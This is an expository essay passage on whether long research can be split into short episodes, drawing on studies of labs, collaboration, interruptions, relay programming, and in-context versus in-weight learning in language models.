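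Dunbar also recorded a discovery as it happened, in which several people made a representational change together in one afternoon. A postdoctoral researcher had expected immune cells that attack the heart to go to the heart, and those that attack the joints to go to the joints, but had found both kinds in both places. Everyone had assumed that a single mechanism brought a cell into an organ and started the disease there. The director asked what the two kinds of cell had in common, others compared the result with earlier experiments, and after two rounds of discussion the group concluded that these must be two separate mechanisms.

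Dunbar asked the postdoctoral researcher after a week, a month, three months and nine months how the discovery had come about. The researcher never mentioned the analogies, or that other people had done part of the reasoning. Scientists who remember having an idea alone, as Poincaré did, may have forgotten a conversation that led to it.

### Devices that outlast students

A laboratory can pursue a question for longer than most of its members stay. Nancy Nersessian and her colleagues studied one that was trying to grow artificial blood vessels. Its director had suspected that the friction of flowing blood affects the cells that line a vessel, and he worked on that idea for more than forty years. The doctoral students who did most of the experiments came and went.

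*Interdisciplinarity in the Making* (Nersessian, 2022) traces the history of one laboratory's flow loop, a device that pumps a liquid as thick as blood over living cells. The 1981 version could produce only a steady flow. A 1989 redesign added pulsing flow, but the device stood on an open bench, and contamination ruined more than half of the experiments. In 1995 a lab member made it small enough to fit inside an incubator.

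A later student wanted to test pieces of artificial vessel in the device, which were thicker than the cells it had held before and not flat. She and another newcomer had to change the width of one slot. They didn't have to work out again how to keep the cells sterile or imitate the flow in an artery, because their predecessors had built those answers into the device. Another student eventually connected an artificial vessel to the bloodstream of a baboon. That took her about five years and was possible only because two earlier members had found ways to make the vessels stronger.

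Looking at a device is not enough to understand it, however. When Nersessian and colleagues asked a new student about the machine that tests the strength of the vessels, she could say only that it had a hook, that it pulled, and that it had a sign on it saying "DO NOT TOUCH". When they asked a senior student about a different device, he took down its earlier versions and explained what had been wrong with each. A newcomer needs to know this history to improve a device without repeating old mistakes, and it is passed on mostly through conversation. If everyone who knows it leaves, the laboratory is in much the same position as Tweney was with Faraday's index sheet. The study follows only one successful laboratory, so we can't tell from it how often such knowledge gets lost.

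### When a leading scientist dies

A collaborator's contribution is hard to measure because productive scientists choose to work with each other. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008; journal version 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang got around this by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active and had an average of 47 coauthors each. They compared those coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. The deaths had nothing to do with how the coauthors' work was going.

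After a scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. The drop became statistically significant only after three or four years, and output did not recover. Grief would probably have caused an early drop followed by a recovery. The delay makes sense if coauthors first use up the ideas they already shared with the scientist, and if they feel the loss most when they next apply for a grant.

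The data allowed several tests of what the coauthors had lost:

- **Skills.** If they mainly missed a pair of hands on current projects, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than others. They suffered only slightly more, and the difference was not significant.
- **Influence.** Coauthors of scientists with ties to the committees that award grants did no worse than the rest.
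- **Daily contact.** Coauthors at the same institution did no worse than those elsewhere.
- **Ideas.** The quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's lost 12.2%, and coauthors of heavily cited scientists also lost more.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. That is the best reading of the evidence, but it is not certain. The study could not test whether the eminent scientists had influenced journal editors, and it had too little data to show that the losses differed between the four quarters. The average loss was also modest, at less than a tenth of the coauthors' output. Most of them had other collaborators and the literature to draw on.

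### Teaching

Teaching might help a researcher because it requires putting scattered knowledge into an order that somebody else can follow. *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon et al., 2011) compared research proposals that science and engineering students wrote at the beginning and end of an academic year. Students who both taught and did research improved more at stating testable hypotheses and designing valid experiments than students who only did research. Feldon and colleagues adjusted for differences at the start of the year, but they did not assign students to teach at random, so the students who taught may have differed in other ways.

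Experiments with random assignment have mostly used short lessons. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994) found that schoolchildren asked to explain each sentence of a text on blood circulation to themselves learned more than those who read the text twice. Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer (2013) found that students who explained a lesson on camera remembered it better a week later than students who had only studied it.

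Teaching may help more by making the teacher recall the material than by making them reorganise it. Aloysius Koh and colleagues (2018) had some students teach without notes and others teach from a script. Only those without notes benefited, and they did no better than students who wrote down everything they could remember. But a lesson of a few minutes needs little reorganising, so this result may not apply to someone preparing a course on a subject they are still working out.

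Teaching a graduate course did not expose the error in Wiles's proof, but a lecture he gave later helped him repair it.

### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem by posting every small idea in public. He proposed finding a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. According to the theorem, if any fixed share of the squares is marked, even 1%, the marks must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably succeeded. They published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

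A later project set out to lower Zhang's bound of 70 million on the gaps between primes. Within about a year, the participants had used Zhang's and Maynard's methods to reduce it to 246. The problem suited a crowd because anyone could improve one part of the argument and see the bound fall.

Other projects stalled, but the comments stayed online, including failed attempts that a published paper would leave out. In 2010 a Polymath group began work on a question Paul Erdős had asked about sequences of +1 and −1, made some progress, and gave up. Five years later a reader of Terence Tao's blog suggested that the question was connected to Tao's recent research. Tao then solved it with a proof that used a step the group had found. The public record had preserved the group's unfinished reasoning for several years, although Tao had been in the group and knew what to look for.

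### The costs of working together

The comments in the first Polymath project came to about 170,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a mathematician who wanted to join at the end would have needed more than eleven hours to read them. The number of possible contacts within a group also grows quickly. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 people form 6 pairs and 27 people form 351.

Putting people in a room also doesn't guarantee new ideas. Dunbar notes that groups in brainstorming experiments do no better than the same people working separately. He attributes the success of the laboratories he studied to their members' shared goals and overlapping but not identical backgrounds. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it.

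Large and small teams also tend to produce different kinds of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a measure of whether later work cites a paper instead of its sources or together with them:

*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the sources. If *a* is 30 and *b* and *c* are 10 each, *D* is 0.4, which suggests the paper has largely replaced what came before it. If *a* is 10, *b* is 30 and *c* is still 10, *D* is −0.4, which suggests the paper has extended earlier work.

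*D* fell as teams grew. Large teams more often built on recent, popular results, while small teams more often went back to older, less known ones. The same people also scored lower when they worked in larger teams, so who joins large teams doesn't fully explain the pattern. But *D* depends on citation habits as well as ideas. A paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its sources, which lowers the paper's score. Long projects also often need to extend earlier work, as the Polymath group did when it improved Zhang's bound.

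People who work together for years may also come to share blind spots. Utley's *Why A Junto Works* quotes the journalist David Epstein's account of a laboratory in Dunbar's research where everyone had the same specialised background, almost nobody used analogies, and the work produced nothing new. This second-hand account doesn't match Dunbar's chapter, in which all four laboratories used analogies often and the one that made the least progress used 30 analogies, nearly the most. Epstein may have been describing a laboratory that Dunbar studied later.

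Better evidence comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which followed the narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been working when they died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Most of these other scientists had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but mostly cited sources from outside it, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

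The newcomers seldom overturned what the dead scientist had believed. The field had apparently been missing useful ideas that outsiders could have supplied earlier. There is little sign that the eminent scientists had excluded outsiders by controlling money or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field, and even after the death, fewer of them entered subfields where the remaining collaborators were close-knit.

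## Whether long research can be split into short episodes

Long research already consists of episodes, because people stop to sleep and do other work. Poincaré worked on his functions for an hour or two a day, and Zhang also taught calculus. The useful questions are what has to survive the break between episodes, and how short an episode can get before people spend most of it recovering from the break.

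### Darwin's network of enterprise

The American psychologist Howard Gruber, who studied Darwin at length, used the term "network of enterprise" for the way creative people arrange their work over a lifetime. An enterprise is a group of related projects that serve the same end, so a person who gets stuck on one can turn to another. Finishing a project usually suggests the next. Darwin had several enterprises, including geology, barnacles and the origin of species, and he left some of them alone for years. He read a paper on earthworms to the Geological Society of London in 1837 and published his book about them in 1881. Gruber's account describes how Darwin worked, but it can't show whether Darwin would have done better with fewer interests.

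Darwin's days were broken up too. His son Francis recalled that he worked from eight until half past nine and from half past ten until about noon, then considered his day's work done.

Programmers leave more exact records, because their software can log every edit. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session after any 15 minutes without activity. On a typical day, a programmer had several sessions of an hour or less, one of about two hours, and at most one four-hour session. Eight-hour sessions were rare. Some gaps were probably not real breaks, since a programmer who leaves the editor to look something up is still working.

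### Two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a parable to explain why complex things tend to consist of parts within parts. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, each make watches of 1,000 pieces, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart into its pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the group he is assembling.

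Suppose the phone rings with probability *p* each time a watchmaker adds a piece, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. Let *E*ₙ be the average number of additions it takes to complete an assembly of *n* pieces. The watchmaker first has to get *n* − 1 pieces in place and then add one more. With probability *p* the phone rings at that moment and the whole job starts again, so

*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₙ

An assembly of no pieces takes no additions, and it follows that

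*E*ₙ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*

Tempus needs one assembly of 1,000 parts. Hora needs 111 assemblies of ten pieces each: the 100 small groups, the ten larger ones and the watch itself.

| Chance of a call per addition | Tempus's additions per watch | Hora's additions per watch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 |

With a 1% chance of a call, Hora is nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's estimate was 4,000. Saltzer (1996) gives the exact calculation in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, teaching notes for an MIT course, and traces the error to how Simon counted lost work. In effect, Simon counted five additions for each of Hora's attempts at a group. That is about right for an attempt interrupted by a call, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take all ten additions.

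The rest of the table matters more for research than the factor of 2,000. If the phone never rings, Hora is slightly slower than Tempus, because joining groups takes extra work. If it rings once in a thousand additions, Hora is only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. So dividing a job into parts saves a great deal of time when the job needs a much longer unbroken run than the worker usually gets, and otherwise makes little difference.

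### Near-decomposability

Hora's method requires a watch that can be divided into nearly independent parts. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. After a few hours the cubicles within a room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer in each room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. A published theorem is similar, because people who use it need only the statement.

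Simon also applied the parable to problem solving, where a partial result can serve as one of Hora's stable groups if the solver recognises it as progress. Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts on average.

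Hora knows which ten pieces of a watch belong together, but researchers have no such plan, and Wiles had to change his method several times. Saltzer notes that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible but wrong ones. The clicks that signal a correct step are also unreliable. For example, Wiles thought part of his proof was complete when it was flawed.

Simon says that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though many natural ones are. No one has measured how many research problems are nearly decomposable. A finished proof's division into lemmas is weak evidence that its author could have divided the work that way at the start.

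### Picking up an interrupted task

People keep part of their train of thought when the phone rings, whereas Tempus's unfinished watches fell apart completely. Psychologists have measured how much people keep.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat an intention such as "now check the second case" as an ordinary memory that competes with others. The most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. A goal's activation is

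*m* = ln(*n*/√*T*)

where *n* is how many times the person has called it to mind and *T* is the time since it was formed. Someone who concentrates on a new goal can call it to mind about ten times in a second, which gives it an activation of ln 10, or 2.3. If they then think about something else, its activation will be 1.2 when the goal is nine seconds old and 0.7 when it is 25 seconds old. Any new goal that gets the same second of concentration will beat it.

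To become the most active goal again, the old goal needs extra activation from a cue, which can be something in view or something the person thinks of. The cue works only if the person linked it to the goal by attending to both together before the break, and notices it again afterwards. A note that a researcher first writes after coming back therefore can't serve as the cue.

Several experiments fit the model. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions, with interruptions lasting up to a minute. Hodgetts (2006) found that the delay rose quickly between short and medium interruptions and then barely increased. In *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption*, people solving a puzzle resumed faster if they had a moment to take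 in visual cues before the break, but more slowly if those cues changed during it.

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, studied how people use the moment before an interruption. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned tank missions on a computer while thinking aloud. The software switched each of them to a radar task thirty times, for half a minute each time. Some had eight seconds' warning before each switch, and the others had none. Of the remarks in which people prepared to return to the planning, 62% were about what to do next, such as reducing a tank's load of ammunition, and 38% were about what they had just been doing.

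At first, the people who were warned resumed about four seconds sooner than those who weren't. By the second of three sessions the difference was no longer significant, because the people without a warning had improved. The benefit was too small to justify eight seconds of preparation.

Cues also have to be conspicuous. *Huh, what was I doing?* (Trafton, Altmann and Brock, 2005) reports a later experiment with the same task and 44 students. Some students saw a red arrow pointing to their last action when they returned to the task. They resumed faster than students who found the mouse cursor where they had left it, who did no better than students with no cue. Two earlier studies by another group had found little or no benefit from a marker. Trafton and colleagues suggest that those studies may have missed a saving of a few seconds because they measured the time for the whole task.

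An interruption of a few seconds can make someone lose their place. In Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, people had to carry out a series of steps in order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they did the wrong step next, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The interruptions did not increase mistakes within a step. A mathematician interrupted during a long calculation may therefore skip a case, even if they can still do each part correctly.

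All of these breaks are far shorter than a night or a sabbatical. Trafton and colleagues say their equation works reasonably well up to a few tens of seconds, so nobody should use it to predict how much of an idea a researcher will remember after several months.

The programming records cover longer breaks. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions with any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. In one of the two main sets of records, they made their first edit without looking at other parts of the code in only 7.5% of sessions. Some of the time before the first edit is useful work rather than recovery, since a programmer may spend the first half hour hunting for an error. But people clearly have to rebuild something before they can continue.

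In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. Parnin and Rugaber cite research in which written notes helped people remember a task, but people who wrote them recalled less of the surrounding detail than people who made a mental note. A researcher who stops for the night would probably benefit from writing down the next step and spending a minute thinking about why it comes next.

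### Ten minutes per person

In all of those experiments, the same person came back after the break. From September to November 2018, the research nonprofit Ought tried having a new person take over each time. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists this "relay programming" among its experiments on whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into self-contained pieces. This interested Ought because one proposal for building safe AI systems combines many small, separate pieces of thinking.

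The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a window for code. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of it before took over, and so on until somebody found the answer or the chain stopped.

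The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Ought estimated that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes on each, though some problems got far more time than others, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program handled the first digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program within ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was counted as wrong because it was off by about one part in a hundred million.

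One player later described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the entire turn reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also began to label their notes so that others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turn tidying the document instead of coding. They were trying to reorganize the work into parts that could survive interruptions while the interruptions continued.

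The organisers had no comparison group of people working alone under the same conditions, and most players were new to the format and might have improved with practice. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such problems. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said later that the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

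The ten-minute time limit was also severe. A player who needs eight minutes to read the notes has two minutes left to work, but would have 52 if the turn lasted an hour. The experiment is therefore better evidence about turns that are too short to both read the notes and work than about handoffs in general.

### The case for unbroken thought

The relay results fit a common belief among researchers that serious thinking can't be broken into short pieces. There are several reasons for this belief, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

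Researchers don't write down everything they understand. After six months on a problem, a mathematician has a sense of which approaches are hopeless and which definitions will cause trouble, but might struggle to explain either. Tweney could not follow Faraday's thinking from one of the index sheets Faraday kept, which suggests how much a reader can miss. This understanding is lost when someone else takes over the work, but a person who stops for the night still has it the next day. Faraday himself could use such sheets years later, at least until his memory failed.

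Each step of an argument may also depend on the last. Different people then can't work on the steps at the same time, but an expert can still take breaks between steps by keeping each result in long-term memory. Breaks probably do the most damage in the middle of a step, when a person is holding several unfinished pieces that make sense only together. Someone in the middle of a delicate calculation may therefore need to avoid interruptions for perhaps two hours, but not for years.

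The best argument for keeping one person on a problem may be that new concepts form slowly. A player who leaves after ten minutes has no time to learn to see the problem in a new way, and the next player starts from the beginning. But slow learning doesn't require unbroken attention. The Edinburgh rats built up their schema in sessions spread over weeks, and a break may even help someone who is stuck on a wrong idea.

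A chain of people can also improve something that none of them understands. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) had people take turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the players' understanding of why did not improve. When players could pass on their theories, the theories sometimes held back the next person, perhaps because they discouraged experimenting. But every player could see how fast the wheel had rolled, and most research doesn't provide such a quick and reliable measure of progress.

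### Continuous attention and a continuous learner

"Unbroken thought" can mean that a person's attention never leaves the problem, or that the same person keeps coming back to it, changed by the earlier work. Human research clearly doesn't need unbroken attention for more than a few hours at a time. The evidence on whether it needs the same person to keep coming back is harder to interpret.

| Case | Time between handoffs | Who continued the work | Result |
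|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem | Usually a day or less | The same person, later with Taylor | Proof |
| The artificial blood vessel laboratory | Years | New students, who could ask older ones | A vessel working in a baboon |
| Hamilton's programme for the Poincaré conjecture | Years | Perelman, after long study | Proof |
| Relay programming | Ten minutes | Strangers with notes | 4 of 40 problems |

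Perelman built on work that Hamilton had done, so one person can take over a problem from another. But Perelman and the laboratory's students had years to learn and people they could question, while the relay players had ten minutes and no one to ask. The cases also differ in many other ways, including the difficulty of the problems, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

An experiment could test whether relays do badly because each person lacks the previous person's memories or because the turns are too short. Some people would work alone on a Project Euler problem in ten-minute turns on different days, while others would work in a relay with the same notes and time limit. If the people working alone did much better, what they remembered between turns would explain most of the gap. If they did about as badly as the relay, the problem would be that the turns are too short.

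An AI instance that restarts from its notes falls between these two groups, because it has the same general skills as whoever wrote them but no memory of the work beyond the notes. It can read a ten-page document in far less than ten minutes, which removes one of the relay players' main handicaps. It could still inherit a mistake like the one 41 people passed along, if the notes describe the faulty line as finished and no one tests it.

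## Learning in context and learning in weights

An AI instance that restarts from its notes relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in its context window without changing its weights. In-weight learning stores something new by changing the weights. Companies use in-weight learning to build a model and normally stop changing the weights after that, so an instance at work has only in-context learning.

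### One definition, learned twice

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) made up news items to test how models take in new information. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 7 × 4, or 28.

Suppose the prompt contains this definition and then the question about 3 and 4. For each token, the model computes a query (roughly, what information would help here), a key (what information this token offers) and a value (the information itself), all of them lists of numbers. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each earlier one, which gives scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It then adds up the values, and the value of token *i* gets the share

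*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ)/Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Researchers call this operation attention. If three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 0, their shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Attention can bring the formula from the definition to the place where the model is working out the answer. Nothing remains after the session, so "addiplication" is again an unknown word in a new session without the definition.

A developer could instead train the definition into the model. The model predicts each token of the sentence from the tokens before it, and its error on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one. The error is 4.6 if *p* is 1% and 0.1 if *p* is 90%. The training program then changes every weight *w* a little in the direction that reduces the error:

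new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

where *η* is a small learning rate. After enough of these gradient steps, the model can complete the definition even when the context is otherwise empty.

Completing a definition is easier than using it. Park and colleagues wrote 75 news items with 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences, and tested the Qwen 2.5 family of open models. When the prompt included the news item, all but the two smallest models answered most questions correctly. After training on the item alone, they did much worse.

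### Facts that a model can recite but not use

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared learning in context with learning in weights on the same material, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One set of sentences described fictional celebrities, for example Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and always gave the name first. The model was then given a description and had to pick the right name from four. With all the sentences in its context, it was nearly perfect. When it was trained on them instead, its accuracy was near zero, worse than guessing. It picked other names, which had come after a description in training.

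The gap was smaller when the facts supported each other. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has a second way to infer that eagles are birds, and trained models did better than chance on such questions, though in-context learning still did better. The experiments used one model, now old, and mostly nonsense words. For the largest sets of documents, the researchers could put only an eighth of the material in the context, because more of it caused interference.

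Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, found the same weakness in small models trained from scratch. The models learned many codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. They could recite a codebook, and could encode a message with any of its symbols if the codebook was in the context. Without the codebook in context, they almost always failed on symbols they had seen in its definition but never in an encoded message.

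Animals can be better than artificial agents at learning where things are before they need them. Rats that explore a maze when they are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food, but run straight to it later when they are hungry. In a similar test, artificial agents that had practised finding 15 of the 20 objects in a maze were poor at finding the other five, though they had passed them many times.

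Putting a record of the relevant experience back into the context largely solved the codebook problem and helped in the maze. But the experimenters ensured that the retrieved records always included the right one. Faraday, by contrast, had the right record in 1849 but didn't know to look for it. The models also had to be trained to use their context. Without suitable training examples, a model tested on reversing facts got only about 12% right, even with the right record in its context.

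If large models behave the same way, a result trained into the weights in March may help in June only if the new question resembles the form in which the model learned it.

### Why success in context leaves little in the weights

*The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) uses these two kinds of learning to explain why people sometimes learn better from examples grouped by type and sometimes from shuffled ones. In one earlier experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour gave one coordinate and the animal gave the other, so 9 examples were enough to work out where the other 16 belonged. When the examples were grouped, 47 of 58 people managed this, compared with 36 of 60 when they were shuffled.

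A network that could learn only in its weights never worked out the other 16 positions. Grouping the examples also made it forget the first group while it learned the second, much as training on penguins damaged what the bird network had learned about robins. Russin and colleagues then trained another network on thousands of similar tasks until it could learn a new one in context. This network worked out the missing positions and, like people, did better when the examples were grouped. When they rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied, in-context learning failed. The resulting errors changed the network's weights, and it learned better from shuffled examples than from grouped ones.

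Errors drive gradient steps, so if the context already supplies the right answer, the network makes hardly any error and its weights hardly change. When Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to the examples, it learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but it retained more once the examples were gone. People who learn simple associations under a heavier load on working memory also learn more slowly and retain more.

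Park and colleagues ran into the same effect in practice. When each training text put the news item before questions and answers about it, the models learned almost nothing, because the item made the answers easy to predict. Textbooks also define a term before using it, so they may be poor training material for the same reason.

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) directly compared 530 people with small networks of the type used in language models. Each trial showed seven pictures and seven numbers in a ring, and the correct number was three places clockwise from the target picture. Learners could discover this rule or memorise a number for each picture. When all pictures were equally common in training, people scored 86% on new pictures, which required the rule, and 7% on a test of memory for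 old ones. When a few pictures dominated, people scored 17% on new pictures and 97% on the memory test. The networks showed the same pattern, but only people benefited from seeing varied examples early in training.

"In-weight" is only an analogy for how these people learned. They memorised the pictures within one experiment, and much of that learning may have relied on the brain's fast system.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

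James McClelland, who helped develop the theory of complementary learning systems, co-wrote both of Lampinen's studies. The neocortex is a good match for a model's weights because both learn gradually from many examples, store different things in overlapping connections, and lose old knowledge if new material comes all at once. Like the hippocampus, a context can make use of a single event immediately, but the two have little else in common.

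| | Hippocampus | Context window |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in an event | Strengthens connections between neurons | Holds the text and changes no weights |
| What it keeps | A compressed pattern that a cue can complete | The exact tokens |
| How long it lasts | Fades over days to years | Does not fade, but goes when the application clears it |
| Effect on the slow learner | Replay trains the neocortex | None, unless a developer trains the model on the text |

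Russin and colleagues compare the context with working memory in the prefrontal cortex. Lampinen and colleagues compare the hippocampus with a store of past experiences that can be retrieved into the context. This is a better match because the stored records outlast the session. An instance with good notes therefore has a rough counterpart for each part of the brain's system, but it still lacks replay.

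### The cost of a full context

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons. That is 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Software can avoid most of the repeated computation by storing the keys and values of text the model has already processed. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, with a 98% discount for stored text. Rereading a nearly full window in each of 1,000 requests would then cost about $160 instead of $8,000. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the model read about 100 tokens for each one it wrote.

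Accuracy also falls as a context fills. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that the models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made least use of evidence near the middle of a text, even when it was at most 16,000 tokens long.

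*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Overall scores for lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than those for lengths up to 128,000. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. The test cut out the middle of any text too long for a model's window, so a steep drop can simply result from a short window.

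Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding particular passages fell from 85 to 50, while its score for learning a task from examples in the context was still 98. An instance may therefore apply a new definition correctly as long as it finds the definition, but miss an earlier result that it needs.

The attention formula suggests one reason. Suppose a context contains one useful token and *N* others that all score zero. The useful token needs a score of ln *N* to get half of the total attention, which is 6.9 for a thousand other tokens and 13.8 for a million. This is at most part of the explanation, because real models have many layers and can learn to score tokens very differently.

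Newer models' scores fall less as the input gets longer. The GraphWalks test gives a model a long list of connections to follow from a given starting point. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 at 256,000 tokens to 68.1 at a million, while the stronger Claude Mythos 5's fell from 91.1 to 79.4. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on an easier version of the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) likewise reports that several leading models did well on texts of 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed when the tasks became harder.

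A different design may help models handle longer text. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that selects a small part of its stored text to attend to. Its question-answering score fell by only 8.8% as the stored text grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. But a proof may depend on many passages at once, while answering a question usually takes only a few.

Training with longer windows can also make a model's weights worse. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models got better at answering questions from memory as the training window grew, up to a point, and then got worse. On two groups of short tests, the decline began at a window of only 2,048 tokens. Developers can avoid some of this decline by saving long texts for the later stages of training.

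### What fixed weights prevent

A mathematician who invents a concept and uses it for a year no longer has to think about its definition, because the concept has become a chunk. A model with fixed weights can't acquire a chunk this way. The concept has to be in the context in every session, and each use depends on attention retrieving it.

The definition of addiplication takes only about twenty tokens, but expertise takes far more. A chess master may know 10,000 to 100,000 patterns. Describing them at 50 tokens each would take between half a million and five million tokens, or up to five full context windows. Reading the descriptions probably wouldn't give an AI instance a master's quick recognition, just as a beginner can't play like a master after reading a book of positions.

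How much this matters depends on how new the concept is. A large model's weights already contain the standard theorems and techniques of most fields, and many new ideas combine old ones. An instance can also give a new idea a short name and use it for the rest of the session. Entirely new words may be harder to learn in context. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Process Learning* that the ability to learn in context with arbitrary new tokens appeared early in a model's training and soon faded, though a change in the training method could preserve it.

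No one has measured how much fixed weights slow down a long research project. The comparison with humans suggests the slowdown would be greatest when a problem needs a new framework with dozens of unfamiliar, interdependent concepts.

### Ways to change weights during work

The simplest way to produce better in-weight learning is to have the model write its own training material. Park and colleagues cite the Edinburgh rats and research on replay among their inspirations for this. Their most successful method, Self-QA, works as follows:

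1. The model reads the definition of addiplication and writes many questions about it, such as "What is the addiplication of 2 and 5?" or "Does the order matter?"
2. In a separate conversation, again with the definition in the context, it answers each question. The answer to the first is 35. For the second, it can work out that 3 and 4 give 28 while 4 and 3 give 21.
3. The program removes the definition and keeps the questions and answers.
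4. Gradient steps train the model to give each answer when it sees only the question.
5. The researchers test the model on other questions, without the definition.

For the larger models, Self-QA worked nearly as well as in-context learning on mathematics and coding, but it helped less with the other kinds of news. Training on paraphrases of the definition did little, so the benefit came from working out consequences rather than from repetition alone. Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result by adding a model's own inferences to the training data. The trained model often did better than one given the facts in context.

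The weakness of this method is that someone has to guess in advance which consequences will matter, whereas with retrieval that choice can wait until the question is known. A model that has practised a hundred sums with addiplication may still fail on a question about it that comes up in a proof.

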